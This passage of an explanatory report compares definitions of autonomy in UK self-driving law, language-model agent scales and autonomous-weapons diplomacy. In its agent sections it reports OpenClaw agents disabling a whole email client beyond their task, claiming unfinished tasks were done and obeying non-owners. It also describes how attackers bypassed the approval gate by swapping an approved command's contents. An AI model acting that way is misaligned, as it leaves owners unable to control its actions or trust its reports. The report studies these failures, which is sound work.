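| Car whose user must take over on request | True | False | False | Yes |
| Robotaxi watched by a remote operator who is ready to intervene | True | False | True | No |
| Robotaxi whose remote staff only advise | True | False | False | Yes |

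The first car fails section 1(5) only because its driver is monitoring it. If the driver falls asleep, M becomes false and, on a literal reading of the section, the car begins to travel "autonomously". That does not make it self-driving under the Act, because section 1(5) is only one part of the test. To pass the whole "self-driving test", a vehicle must have been designed or adapted with the intention that it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* add that a vehicle is not capable of travelling autonomously if it needs an individual to monitor it to keep it safe or legal.

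The second car is at Level 3. Its user, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", doesn't have to monitor the driving. The car issues a "transition demand" when it needs them to take over, and they then have a fixed period to get ready. The government must set requirements so that, as far as reasonably practicable, the car keeps driving safely throughout this period and deals safely with a user who never responds. Under J3016, which is less strict, a Level 3 car may be able to stop in its lane if the user doesn't respond, but it doesn't need this ability.

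While an authorised car drives itself, the user-in-charge has immunity from offences arising from the way it drives, and the company responsible for the car faces civil penalties instead. The immunity ends at the end of the transition period.

The third vehicle fails because "an individual" can be anywhere, so moving the safety driver from the front seat to an office makes no difference to M. But the self-driving test concerns what the vehicle can do, so a robotaxi could still pass if its operator were only a precaution. Regulators would then need to work out what would have happened if the operator had not intervened, perhaps by replaying each intervention in a simulator.

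The equipment remote staff use can determine whether they are only advising. Wendling describes a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If a person in the operations centre steers the robotaxi with a joystick, that is remote driving and the robotaxi is at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the robotaxi carries out the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance and the robotaxi is at Level 4. In the British formula, C is true while the person is steering with the joystick. Sending instructions probably doesn't make C true, though specifying a detailed enough path comes close to controlling the vehicle's motion.

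Other arrangements are harder to classify. Suppose one operator watches 20 robotaxis on screens and can order any of them to stop. It is unclear whether glancing at each screen every minute is monitoring, or whether a stop order that takes effect after 10 seconds is "immediate intervention". Section 44, which lists the defined terms for this part of the Act, includes neither "monitor" nor "immediate". Under the Act, licensed robotaxi operators are also meant to have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. An operator that did this too attentively could make M true, so a certifier would need a limit on how attentive an operator can be, and the Act does not set one.

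### "Safely" and "legally"

Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. Whether a vehicle meets them depends on where and in what circumstances it travels, so a car might pass the test on motorways in daylight and fail it everywhere else. Each authorisation must specify these locations and circumstances, which are the Act's equivalent of an operational design domain.

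When judging safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires the government to write principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer with these vehicles than they would otherwise be.

A self-driving car could meet the second aim without meeting the first. Suppose that, over the same distance, drivers as a whole injure 10 people, careful and competent drivers injure 5, and a self-driving car would injure 7. Replacing ordinary drivers with this car would make the roads safer, but the car would still be less safe than a careful and competent driver. In this respect, the first aim is stricter than the common demand that self-driving cars be better than the average driver.

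The careful and competent driver is a reference driver, like those in Xiao and colleagues' crash simulations, but the Act does not specify this driver's reaction time or braking limit. RSS could supply these numbers if people agreed on its parameters.

The test for "legally" in section 44 uses a hypothetical driver. A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would have been an offence, or would have led to a penalty charge, "were an individual in control of it". The rule assumes that nobody can prove anything about this individual's state of mind. A speeding vehicle therefore commits an infraction, because speeding is an offence whatever the driver was thinking, but a vehicle cannot commit an offence that requires proof of intention or knowledge.

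This avoids having to decide whether software has intentions. It also makes "legally" fairly easy to check for a single drive, since an auditor can compare a recording with existing traffic law. Estimating the risk of future infractions is harder, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A vehicle can pass the test with a small risk of infractions, but a single infraction gives the Secretary of State grounds to suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

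### The principles and rules still to come

The UK government published a draft of the principles for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). There are ten, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. They draw on five themes of careful and competent driving: vehicle control, hazard perception and reaction, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions (UK government ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

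*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, reports that the government had earlier decided it did not need separate principles for explainability, cyber resilience, or the ability to drive without human monitoring or control. Leaving out the last of these makes some sense because section 1(5) already covers it, but a regulator looking for help interpreting "monitor" and "immediate" may not find it in the principles.

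The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before it takes effect, and the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until then. Detailed regulations on authorisation and operator licensing are to follow under powers in the Act. In June, the roads minister told MPs to expect the full framework by late 2027, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

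### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Few car buyers read standards or statutes, and a feature's name may be most of what they know about it. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite research from 2021 in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. The same research found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist".

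Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so its driver must pay attention at all times. Early versions checked for attention by sensing hands on the steering wheel. Wendling recalls that drivers could fool the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel, and that some left the driver's seat.

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department argued that the names and accompanying advertising suggested the cars could drive themselves, when they needed constant supervision. While the case was pending, Tesla changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

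In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The penalty was a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences, which the department put on hold to give the company time to comply. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and would avoid the suspension.

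The label was at fault, so the accusation would have stood however well the software drove, as long as the cars still needed supervision. "Level 2" would have been accurate, but most buyers would have learned nothing from it. The 2026 description, with its "continual driver supervision necessary", would probably have served them better than either label. Britain links such claims to its legal test, so if the government suspends a vehicle's authorisation, nobody may market it as an automated vehicle.

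### Criticisms of the levels

Kim and colleagues review a decade of complaints about J3016. Consumers understand the two ends of the scale but not the middle, where the cars on sale fall. People also treat the level numbers, 0 to 5, as a ranking, although under the standard they are only names. Critics worry that ranking the levels makes replacing the driver seem like the natural goal and partial automation like an unfinished version of it.

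Critics also object that J3016 assigns each job to either the human or the system, and so does not easily accommodate designs in which they share it. In "haptic shared control", for example, driver and system both apply force to the steering wheel, and each can sense the other's input. A J3016 level cannot show how much authority each has.

Specialists have trouble with the levels too. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, but J3016 excludes it because it intervenes only momentarily. A steering system would have to steer continuously, as lane centring does, to qualify.

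Wendling replies that J3016 is "a convention" that could have been different, and that critics could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. She also describes it as an engineering standard that "is not really aimed at the general public". The first reply is persuasive, because a vocabulary cannot be false in the way that a safety claim can, and J3016 states that it imposes no requirements. The second is weaker. The standard's guiding principles include being useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse", so J3016 has missed one of its aims if the public misunderstands the levels.

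Kim and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts and concluded that a clearly superior scheme would be hard to design. An earlier study they cite looked for better names and found none that was best for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute proposes three modes for the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. This is simpler, but it adds to the confusion over "autonomous". A car that drives itself until it asks the user to take over travels autonomously under Britain's Act, but is "automated" in the German scheme, which keeps "autonomous" for cars that need no driver.

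## Autonomy scales for language-model agents

The driving levels cover a single task, but an AI agent built on a language model may do hundreds. Such an agent combines the model with a program, often called a harness, that carries out the actions the model outputs and returns the results so the model can choose the next action. This lets the agent send email, run commands and manage files. Several researchers have adapted the driving levels to these agents, but their scales can rate the same software very differently.

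### Two ratings of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps, files and command line. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used it to run six agents with their own email accounts. Twenty researchers tested the agents for two weeks, often by trying to break them. The paper rates the agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) rates the OpenClaw platform "L2/L4" on a scale from 1 to 5, meaning level 2 as designed and level 4 as many people use it.

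The two groups studied slightly different versions of the same software. Shapira and colleagues upgraded theirs on 10 February 2026, and Li and colleagues examined the March release. The version difference probably explains little of the gap, because the scales differ. Shapira and colleagues took their scale from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) by Mirsky, who also co-wrote *Agents of Chaos*. Li and colleagues adapted theirs from Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should be liable for harm that agents cause.

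| Level | Mirsky | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows a fixed program | Not used |
| 1 | Supports actions that a person performs | Needs an explicit instruction for every action |
| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks | Proposes actions, and a person approves each one |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand control back | Acts alone within a predefined scope |
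| 4 | Acts alone continuously, but a person can override it | Breaks down complex goals and carries them out from start to finish |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | Operates continuously without human oversight |

On Mirsky's scale, an agent reaches level 3 only if it can tell when a person should take over. Shapira and colleagues concluded that their agents could not do this reliably. In a conflict over keeping information confidential, one agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The agents often stopped to ask for instructions, but Shapira and colleagues distinguish getting stuck from recognising the limits of one's competence.

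Li and colleagues' rating depends mainly on whether the agent asks its owner for approval before acting. They rate OpenClaw level 2 when it asks its owner to confirm risky actions, such as shell commands. If the owner chooses "allow always" for a type of action, the agent stops asking about actions of that type, and they rate it level 4.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had no restrictions on their tools, so they would be at about level 4 on Li and colleagues' scale. An OpenClaw agent that needed approval for every action would be at level 1 on Mirsky's scale, the same level as a grammar checker that changes nothing until the user accepts a suggestion. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. But an agent's levels on the two scales can move in opposite directions. An agent that learned when to ask for help might rise from level 2 to level 3 on Mirsky's scale while depending more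 on people.

### Counting the user's input

Long before language models existed, Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level autonomy scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. In the best-known later wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 5 it acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts first and then reports. At level 10 it ignores the person. If an email agent's owner is asleep, the agent would wait at level 5 but send the email at level 6 once the time for a veto ran out.

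Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An agent can therefore have a high level for sorting email and a low level for sending it. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) still relates its own five levels to the original scale.

An early formal definition does not mention the user at all. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno wrote it in Z, a notation that specifies software with sets and logic. In their hierarchy, an object can perform actions, an agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent with motivations. The last two conditions are essentially:

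agent: goals ≠ ∅

autonomous agent: goals ≠ ∅ AND motivations ≠ ∅

Motivations are higher-level than goals and do not derive from them. This makes the definition hard to apply to OpenClaw, which stores an agent's personality and guidelines in a text file. The contents of that file could be read as motivations or as more instructions from the owner. The formula cannot be used to decide which, because it takes the set of motivations as given.

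In *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos object that this leaves out the user, and base their own definition on the user's input. They write u(t) for the input at time t and ⟨⟩ for no input.

| Level | Formal clause | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A0, non-autonomous | ∀t: u(t) ≠ ⟨⟩ | Always input |
| A1, intermittent | ∀t ∃t′, t″ > t: u(t′) ≠ ⟨⟩ ∧ u(t″) = ⟨⟩ | Input keeps recurring, and so do gaps |
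| A2, eventually autonomous | ∃t ∀t′ > t: u(t′) = ⟨⟩ | After some time, never any input |
| A3, fully autonomous | ∀t: u(t) = ⟨⟩ | Never any input |

These clauses are exact, but A1 covers an enormous range. A system that needs input every two minutes and one that needs it every million minutes, or about 1.9 years, are both A1. Kugele and colleagues therefore add a ratio for a finite period:

α = time steps without user input / all time steps

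The closer α is to 1, the more autonomous the system is. An auditor can calculate α from a log, but cannot prove from any finite log that an agent will never need input again.

The clauses also differ from their explanations. Kugele and colleagues describe A2 as the point after which the system no longer needs input to fulfil its mission, but the clause requires only that no input arrives. An agent whose owner never writes to it again satisfies the A2 clause even if it is stuck waiting for a password. An idle agent similarly scores an α of 1. A better measure would count only periods when the agent did useful work.

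### Goals, roles and authority

The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines autonomy much more strictly. Under its definition, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A robot that completes its whole mission alone would be fully automated but not autonomous, because somebody else chose the mission.

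OpenClaw agents might meet even this standard. Shapira and colleagues let their agents edit any file in their workspace, including those with their operating instructions. It is debatable whether rewriting these files counts as changing a goal, and whether the owner's ability to undo the change counts as oversight. The agents could make such edits but seldom set their own direction, so a definition based on what a system can do could rate them much higher than one based on what it usually does.

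Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Each of their five levels gives the user a different role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the levels with an agent that a user asks to explain the economic impact of generative AI, keeping its model and tools the same throughout. An operator plans the research and calls on the agent for help. An approver is involved only when the agent meets an obstacle, such as needing a password, or is about to take a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

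Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they take to be the capacity to form and carry out intentions. By their account, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may have a lot of autonomy if it works in the background all day. (*Discovering Agents*, with its causal test, uses "agency" in a different sense.)

Instead of counting levels, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reporting the share of important decisions that have a mandatory human gate:

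R = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

R is simple to calculate once somebody has listed the consequential decisions, but it depends on which decisions they include. If an agent must ask before 5 of 20 actions, R is 0.25. If the developer also counts the agent's 40 decisions about which emails to read, R falls to about 0.08, even though the agent has gained no freedom.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a related measure, the number of actions that a person must approve because the software cannot show that they comply with a security policy. It also measures the proportion of tasks that an agent completes without any approvals. An agent can improve its scores by finding a plan with fewer actions that need approval, but its owner could also improve them by loosening the policy.

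For Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, autonomy depends on who has authority over the agent. A mandate is an authorisation that says what an agent may do on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. If J is the set of mandates at time t, then:

J = ∅ → autonomous

J ≠ ∅ → delegated

An autonomous agent in this sense still has an owner who can shut it down. A delegated agent may work for months without supervision and remain delegated. If its client revokes the mandate and nobody turns the agent off, it becomes autonomous without any change to its software. An auditor would have to check contracts and authorisation records to determine whether an agent is delegated or autonomous.

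To compare these definitions, suppose an OpenClaw agent answers routine email without approval but must ask its owner before running each shell command. It can edit its own instructions. In one day it sends 12 emails, changes 3 files and runs 5 commands, and the owner gives it input in 8 separate minutes.

| Definition | Classification of this agent |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 for commands, 7 or higher for email |
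| Luck and d'Inverno | Autonomous only if its instructions count as motivations |
| Kugele and colleagues | A1 if the owner's input keeps recurring; α = 0.994 for the day |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Autonomous if it can change its goal without oversight |
| Mirsky | Level 2 unless it can tell when to hand over control |
| Li and colleagues | Level 2 for commands, 3 or 4 for email |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, with the user as approver |
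| *Molecular LLM Agents* | R = 0.25 if all 20 actions are consequential |
| Ferreira | Delegated, because the owner holds a mandate |

### Capability, permission and behaviour

Much of this variation arises because people use "autonomy" to mean what an agent could do without help, what its set-up allows it to do without asking, or what it does in practice. Evidence about one can be nearly useless for judging the others.

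An evaluator can test a claim about capability by giving the agent tasks and recording how many it completes without help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian report, uses results of this kind from the evaluator METR, which measures a task's difficulty by the time a human professional would need. METR's chart shows the length of task, mostly in software engineering, that agents can complete alone 80% of the time, and Reid and colleagues report that agents' abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024. These results are strong evidence that models can work alone on tasks with checkable answers, but they do not show whether a company using such a model has told it to ask before deleting files.

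The harness determines whether an agent needs approval to act. Reid and colleagues describe checkpoints in the harness as governing an agent's autonomy, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls autonomy "a configurable parameter of the harness", adjustable for each task and tool. An auditor can therefore start checking a claim about permission by reading the harness's settings. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives an example of how much a small difference in set-up can matter. If a workflow saves a Gmail reply written by a language model as a draft, a person still decides whether to send it, whereas a workflow that sends the reply directly removes that decision.

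Reading the settings is not enough, though, because the gate may not work. Li and colleagues list four published vulnerabilities that let attackers bypass OpenClaw's approval system. In one, the software remembered "allow always" for an outer command but did not check the command inside it, so an attacker could get approval for something harmless and then swap the contents. They also say that no agent system has a formal specification of correct approval. One property in such a specification might be:

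always (command runs → owner approved this exact command)

The swapped command is a counterexample. The property would also rule out "allow always", so a specification that permitted standing approvals would need to state exactly which commands each one covers. Unlike most claims about autonomy, this one concerns ordinary software around the model, so engineers could try to prove it without understanding the model.

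Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation, which starts with no user involvement and increases it until the agent reaches a required success rate. The amount of help the agent needs determines its autonomy level. This fits badly with their definition of autonomy as a design decision. Suppose developers design an agent never to consult anyone, but it fails most tasks without advice. Evaluators would keep adding help and might rate the agent at level 3, "user as consultant", although in real use it would carry on alone and make mistakes. The test indicates how much help an agent needs, but a certifier would also have to check whether the agent seeks that help.

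Claims about behaviour require logs of real use that record who started each action, whether anyone approved it, and what happened next. The logs should also show whether reviewers checked what they approved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm, to test whether reviewers notice them.

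### What agents did in use

In Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial of six OpenClaw agents, people started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw agents can act without a new message from their owner through scheduled tasks and a "heartbeat", which by default prompts them every 30 minutes to check for anything that needs attention. The six agents could have used these features to pursue a goal over several days, but they rarely did. Even when told to act autonomously, an agent tended to ask for detailed instructions.

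Faulty software may have been part of the cause, since heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run. But even after the repairs, Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents take this kind of initiative unless someone explicitly told them to. There were exceptions within tasks, such as an agent that spent several hours setting up an email account, researching providers, finding the right tools and fixing its own mistakes. The trial shows that agents with almost unlimited permission may use little of it, but it was small and covered two models from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

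Data on wider use mostly describe how many agents there are and how exposed they are. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had more than 3 million monthly users by late April 2026 and about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet in late March. Attackers could take over at least 15,000 of these installations through known flaws. A hijacked agent that needs no input from its owner would appear highly autonomous on measures such as α, even though it is obeying someone else.

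Figures on approval are harder to find. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 15 production systems that can pause for a person's approval, but this count doesn't show how often people use the feature. Li and colleagues credit Microsoft with finding that most OpenClaw users choose "allow always", but elsewhere they write "many", and they give no percentage. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) gives no such figure either, though it warns that attackers may keep control of an agent through permanently approved tools. There is therefore good evidence for the "L4" in Li and colleagues' rating as a description of what OpenClaw allows, but weaker evidence that it describes what most owners do.

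### How regulators define agents

The European Commission acknowledges in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that people often use the term "AI agent" inconsistently. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared definitions in what they count as eleven regulatory instruments and frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and one academic working paper. They conclude that these definitions repeatedly confuse a model's capability with the architecture of the agent around it.

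Osmond and Jego's clearest example is the G7's focus on "the most advanced foundation models". A very capable model that only writes text cannot change a database, but an older, weaker model can if someone runs it in a loop with write access. Under rules based on the model alone, regulators would examine the first system closely and might miss the second. Osmond and Jego also criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor for reserving "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents, which excludes a single OpenClaw agent with full access to a computer.

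Osmond and Jego go further and reject levels of autonomy altogether. They argue that the change from producing one output to acting in a repeated loop is what matters, and that this is a difference in structure, not degree. The loop does matter, and Reid and colleagues likewise don't count a system as an agent without one. But two agents with identical loops can still differ greatly in autonomy if one asks before every command and the other never does. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition also requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

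They also argue that an agent's purpose cannot become too broad on its own, because its instructions and tools strictly limit it. This is more plausible for tools than for instructions, since Shapira and colleagues' agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners.

### One scale or several measures

A single scale is easy to remember and can give courts and developers a common starting point. Interface proposes that users should generally be liable for harm from agents at levels 1 to 3, and that more responsibility should shift to developers at levels 4 and 5, as it does in Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. It argues this would encourage developers to build in approvals and other controls, because a lower level would reduce their liability.

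In OpenClaw, if choosing "allow always" moves an agent from level 2 to level 4, an owner could shift liability to the developer by turning off a safeguard the developer had provided. Interface recognises the general danger that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability, and says that neither side should escape it entirely. To apply that principle, a court would need to know what the developer designed and what the owner changed, and a single number cannot record this.

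Kugele and colleagues give another reason to avoid a single number. They treat autonomy as a property of individual functions, since a car may drive itself while its passengers choose the music. Similarly, the email agent in the example is free to send replies but not to run commands. An average of the two figures would describe neither function accurately, and a buyer worried about deleted files needs the figure for commands.

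Separate measures are better for verification than a single autonomy level, because each can have its own test. A developer could state which actions need approval, show that the approval gate works, report how well the agent performs without help, and publish how often reviewers catch planted errors. A level could still serve as a summary if the developer published the rule for calculating it. But buyers may not read a page of measures, and developers could advertise whichever one looked best. A standard set of measures would reduce these problems, though people would have to agree on what counts as a consequential decision.

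Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent, tools or environment changed. This would suit an agent with fixed tools, but Shapira and colleagues' agents installed software and could rewrite their own instructions, so a certificate for one of them might soon be out of date.

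## Meaningful human control of weapons and vehicles

At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. A gun that defends a ship against missiles might work this way, because a fast missile leaves little time to ask permission. Diplomats, philosophers and engineers have tried to define when a person with such a veto is really in control, and they usually call this kind of control "meaningful human control".

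### A phrase most states could accept

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 the phrase was central to UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. These talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

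The word "meaningful" suggests that pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not enough control, but it does not specify what counts as enough. States could therefore support the phrase without giving up any weapon they wanted. Liu and Xu find broad agreement on the ideal but significant disagreement about how to apply it. They also note that the US has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous.

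*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Geneva group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. The change did not settle the disagreement. In September 2026 Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Russia also called human control important, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Türkiye had already said, in another United Nations transcript, that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. A navy that requires an officer to approve every shot and one that only requires an officer to switch the gun on could both say that they keep humans in control.

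### A gun with a four-second veto

Suppose a ship's gun has a radar that detects approaching objects 9 km away. Its software takes 3 seconds to classify an object. If it classifies the object as a missile, it alerts an operator, waits 4 seconds and fires unless the operator presses a veto button. The operator needs 6 seconds to compare the object with known air traffic, decide and press the button.

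The designers based the 4 seconds on the fastest missile they expect, which flies at 900 m/s and arrives 10 seconds after detection. Classification takes 3 seconds, and the gun must open fire at least 3 seconds before impact, which leaves 4 seconds for the operator to veto. If the gun waited for approval instead, the operator would approve too late and the missile would hit the ship.

As with the warehouse cart and its stop button, two properties that sound similar have different answers:

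always (veto within 4 s of the alert → the gun does not fire at that object)

always (the object is not a missile → the operator can veto in time)

The first is true if the button works, but the second is false because the operator needs 6 seconds and has only 4. In the counterexample, the software mistakes an airliner for a missile, and the gun opens fire 2 seconds before the operator would have pressed the button.

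But an airliner approaching at 250 m/s takes 36 seconds to cover the 9 km, so the gun could have waited 30 seconds before firing. A veto period that depended on the object's speed would give the operator at least 6 seconds for anything slower than 750 m/s. The operator could still run out of time if many alerts came at once, since 30 seconds is enough for only five checks.

### What the official definitions say about the gun

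Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets US policy on such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition. The gun meets it because, once someone has switched it on, it can fire without any action by the operator.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not specify how long the veto period must be, or whether the judgment must concern each target. A commander who switches the gun on only when missiles are likely has exercised some judgment. One official could consider this appropriate and another could demand a longer veto period without either contradicting the directive. This flexibility has a purpose, since a veto period of 4 seconds may be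 justified against a missile and indefensible against a slow boat. But someone would have to specify what is appropriate for this gun before a certifier could assess whether it complies.

The Geneva group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has a similar definition, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft includes systems whose use causes no deaths, so the gun counts as "lethal" even if it only shoots down missiles.

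The group revised this definition before adopting it in September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. An inspector can therefore examine the gun without having to find out how the navy intends to use it. On this reading, the gun would still meet the definition if it were given a mode in which an officer approves every shot, as long as it could still fire on its own.

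In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. Personnel who tell a weapon to attack a particular formation they have identified have chosen the group themselves, but if they tell it to attack anything in a category, the weapon selects the target. The gun selects its own targets in this sense, since its instructions specify only "missiles".

The December draft is more specific than the directive about what control involves. It says that states should:

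- keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

Engineers could turn most of these into properties. The third becomes "always (mission parameters change → a person approved the change)", once somebody has decided which changes are significant. The fourth is weaker than it may look, because the "or" means that a weapon nobody can call back would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight.

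The draft does not require a veto or a review of each target, so the gun could meet all four conditions with a 4-second veto period or none. The proposed text later included a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The US and Russia forced the removal of this requirement, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two further limits, which concern the target more than the operator. It would ban autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. It would also restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out a civilian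 bus carrying soldiers, which is a legitimate target only while it carries them and may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

The gun does fairly well under these rules because missiles are on the ICRC's list. An inspector could read the target profile to see whether it covers anything else. "Anything approaching at more than 200 m/s" would fail because it also covers airliners. Even with a profile that covers only missiles, the software could still mistake an airliner for a missile, so the ICRC also asks for predictable and reliable identification of targets.

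### What the Geneva talks kept and cut

The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still defines the weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch says certain states, including Russia and the US, insisted on changes that weakened the text.

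A smaller change also matters for verification. The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects "are understood", while the new wording required only that they can be understood. In den Bosch explained the change in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the final session, saying that understanding is difficult to ensure. A good manual might be enough to show that people can understand a weapon, but showing that its operator does understand it would require testing the operator.

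In November the member states met to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By the early hours of the last day, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and "instrument" instead of "protocol", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that states will decide only after that whether it is binding.

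### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account in 2018, which applies to cars as well as weapons. Liu and Xu trace it to a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who would have braked for a child meets the first condition, but a driver having a seizure does not.

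Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these conditions to machines. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Tracing" requires that, for anything the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the controls. The gun could meet both without a veto button if it reliably fired at missiles and nothing else, and an informed captain had taken responsibility for switching it on.

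Tracking is a property of behaviour, so part of it translates into temporal logic. For the gun, two relevant reasons might give:

always (the object is a civilian aircraft → the gun does not fire at it)

always (the object is a missile AND nobody vetoes → eventually within 7 s the gun fires)

Without the second property, a gun that never fired would pass. The 7 seconds consist of 3 for classification and 4 for the veto.

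These formulas cover only the reasons somebody has listed. A captain might also want the gun to hold fire when debris could fall on a crowded ferry, but the proof would not cover that reason unless somebody had thought of it in advance. The gun may also respond to a substitute for a reason instead of the reason itself. If its software recognises civilian aircraft by their transponder signals, the gun will fire at an airliner whose transponder has failed. An engineer can look for such cases by changing one fact at a time in simulation, much as Kenton and colleagues moved the mouse's cheese.

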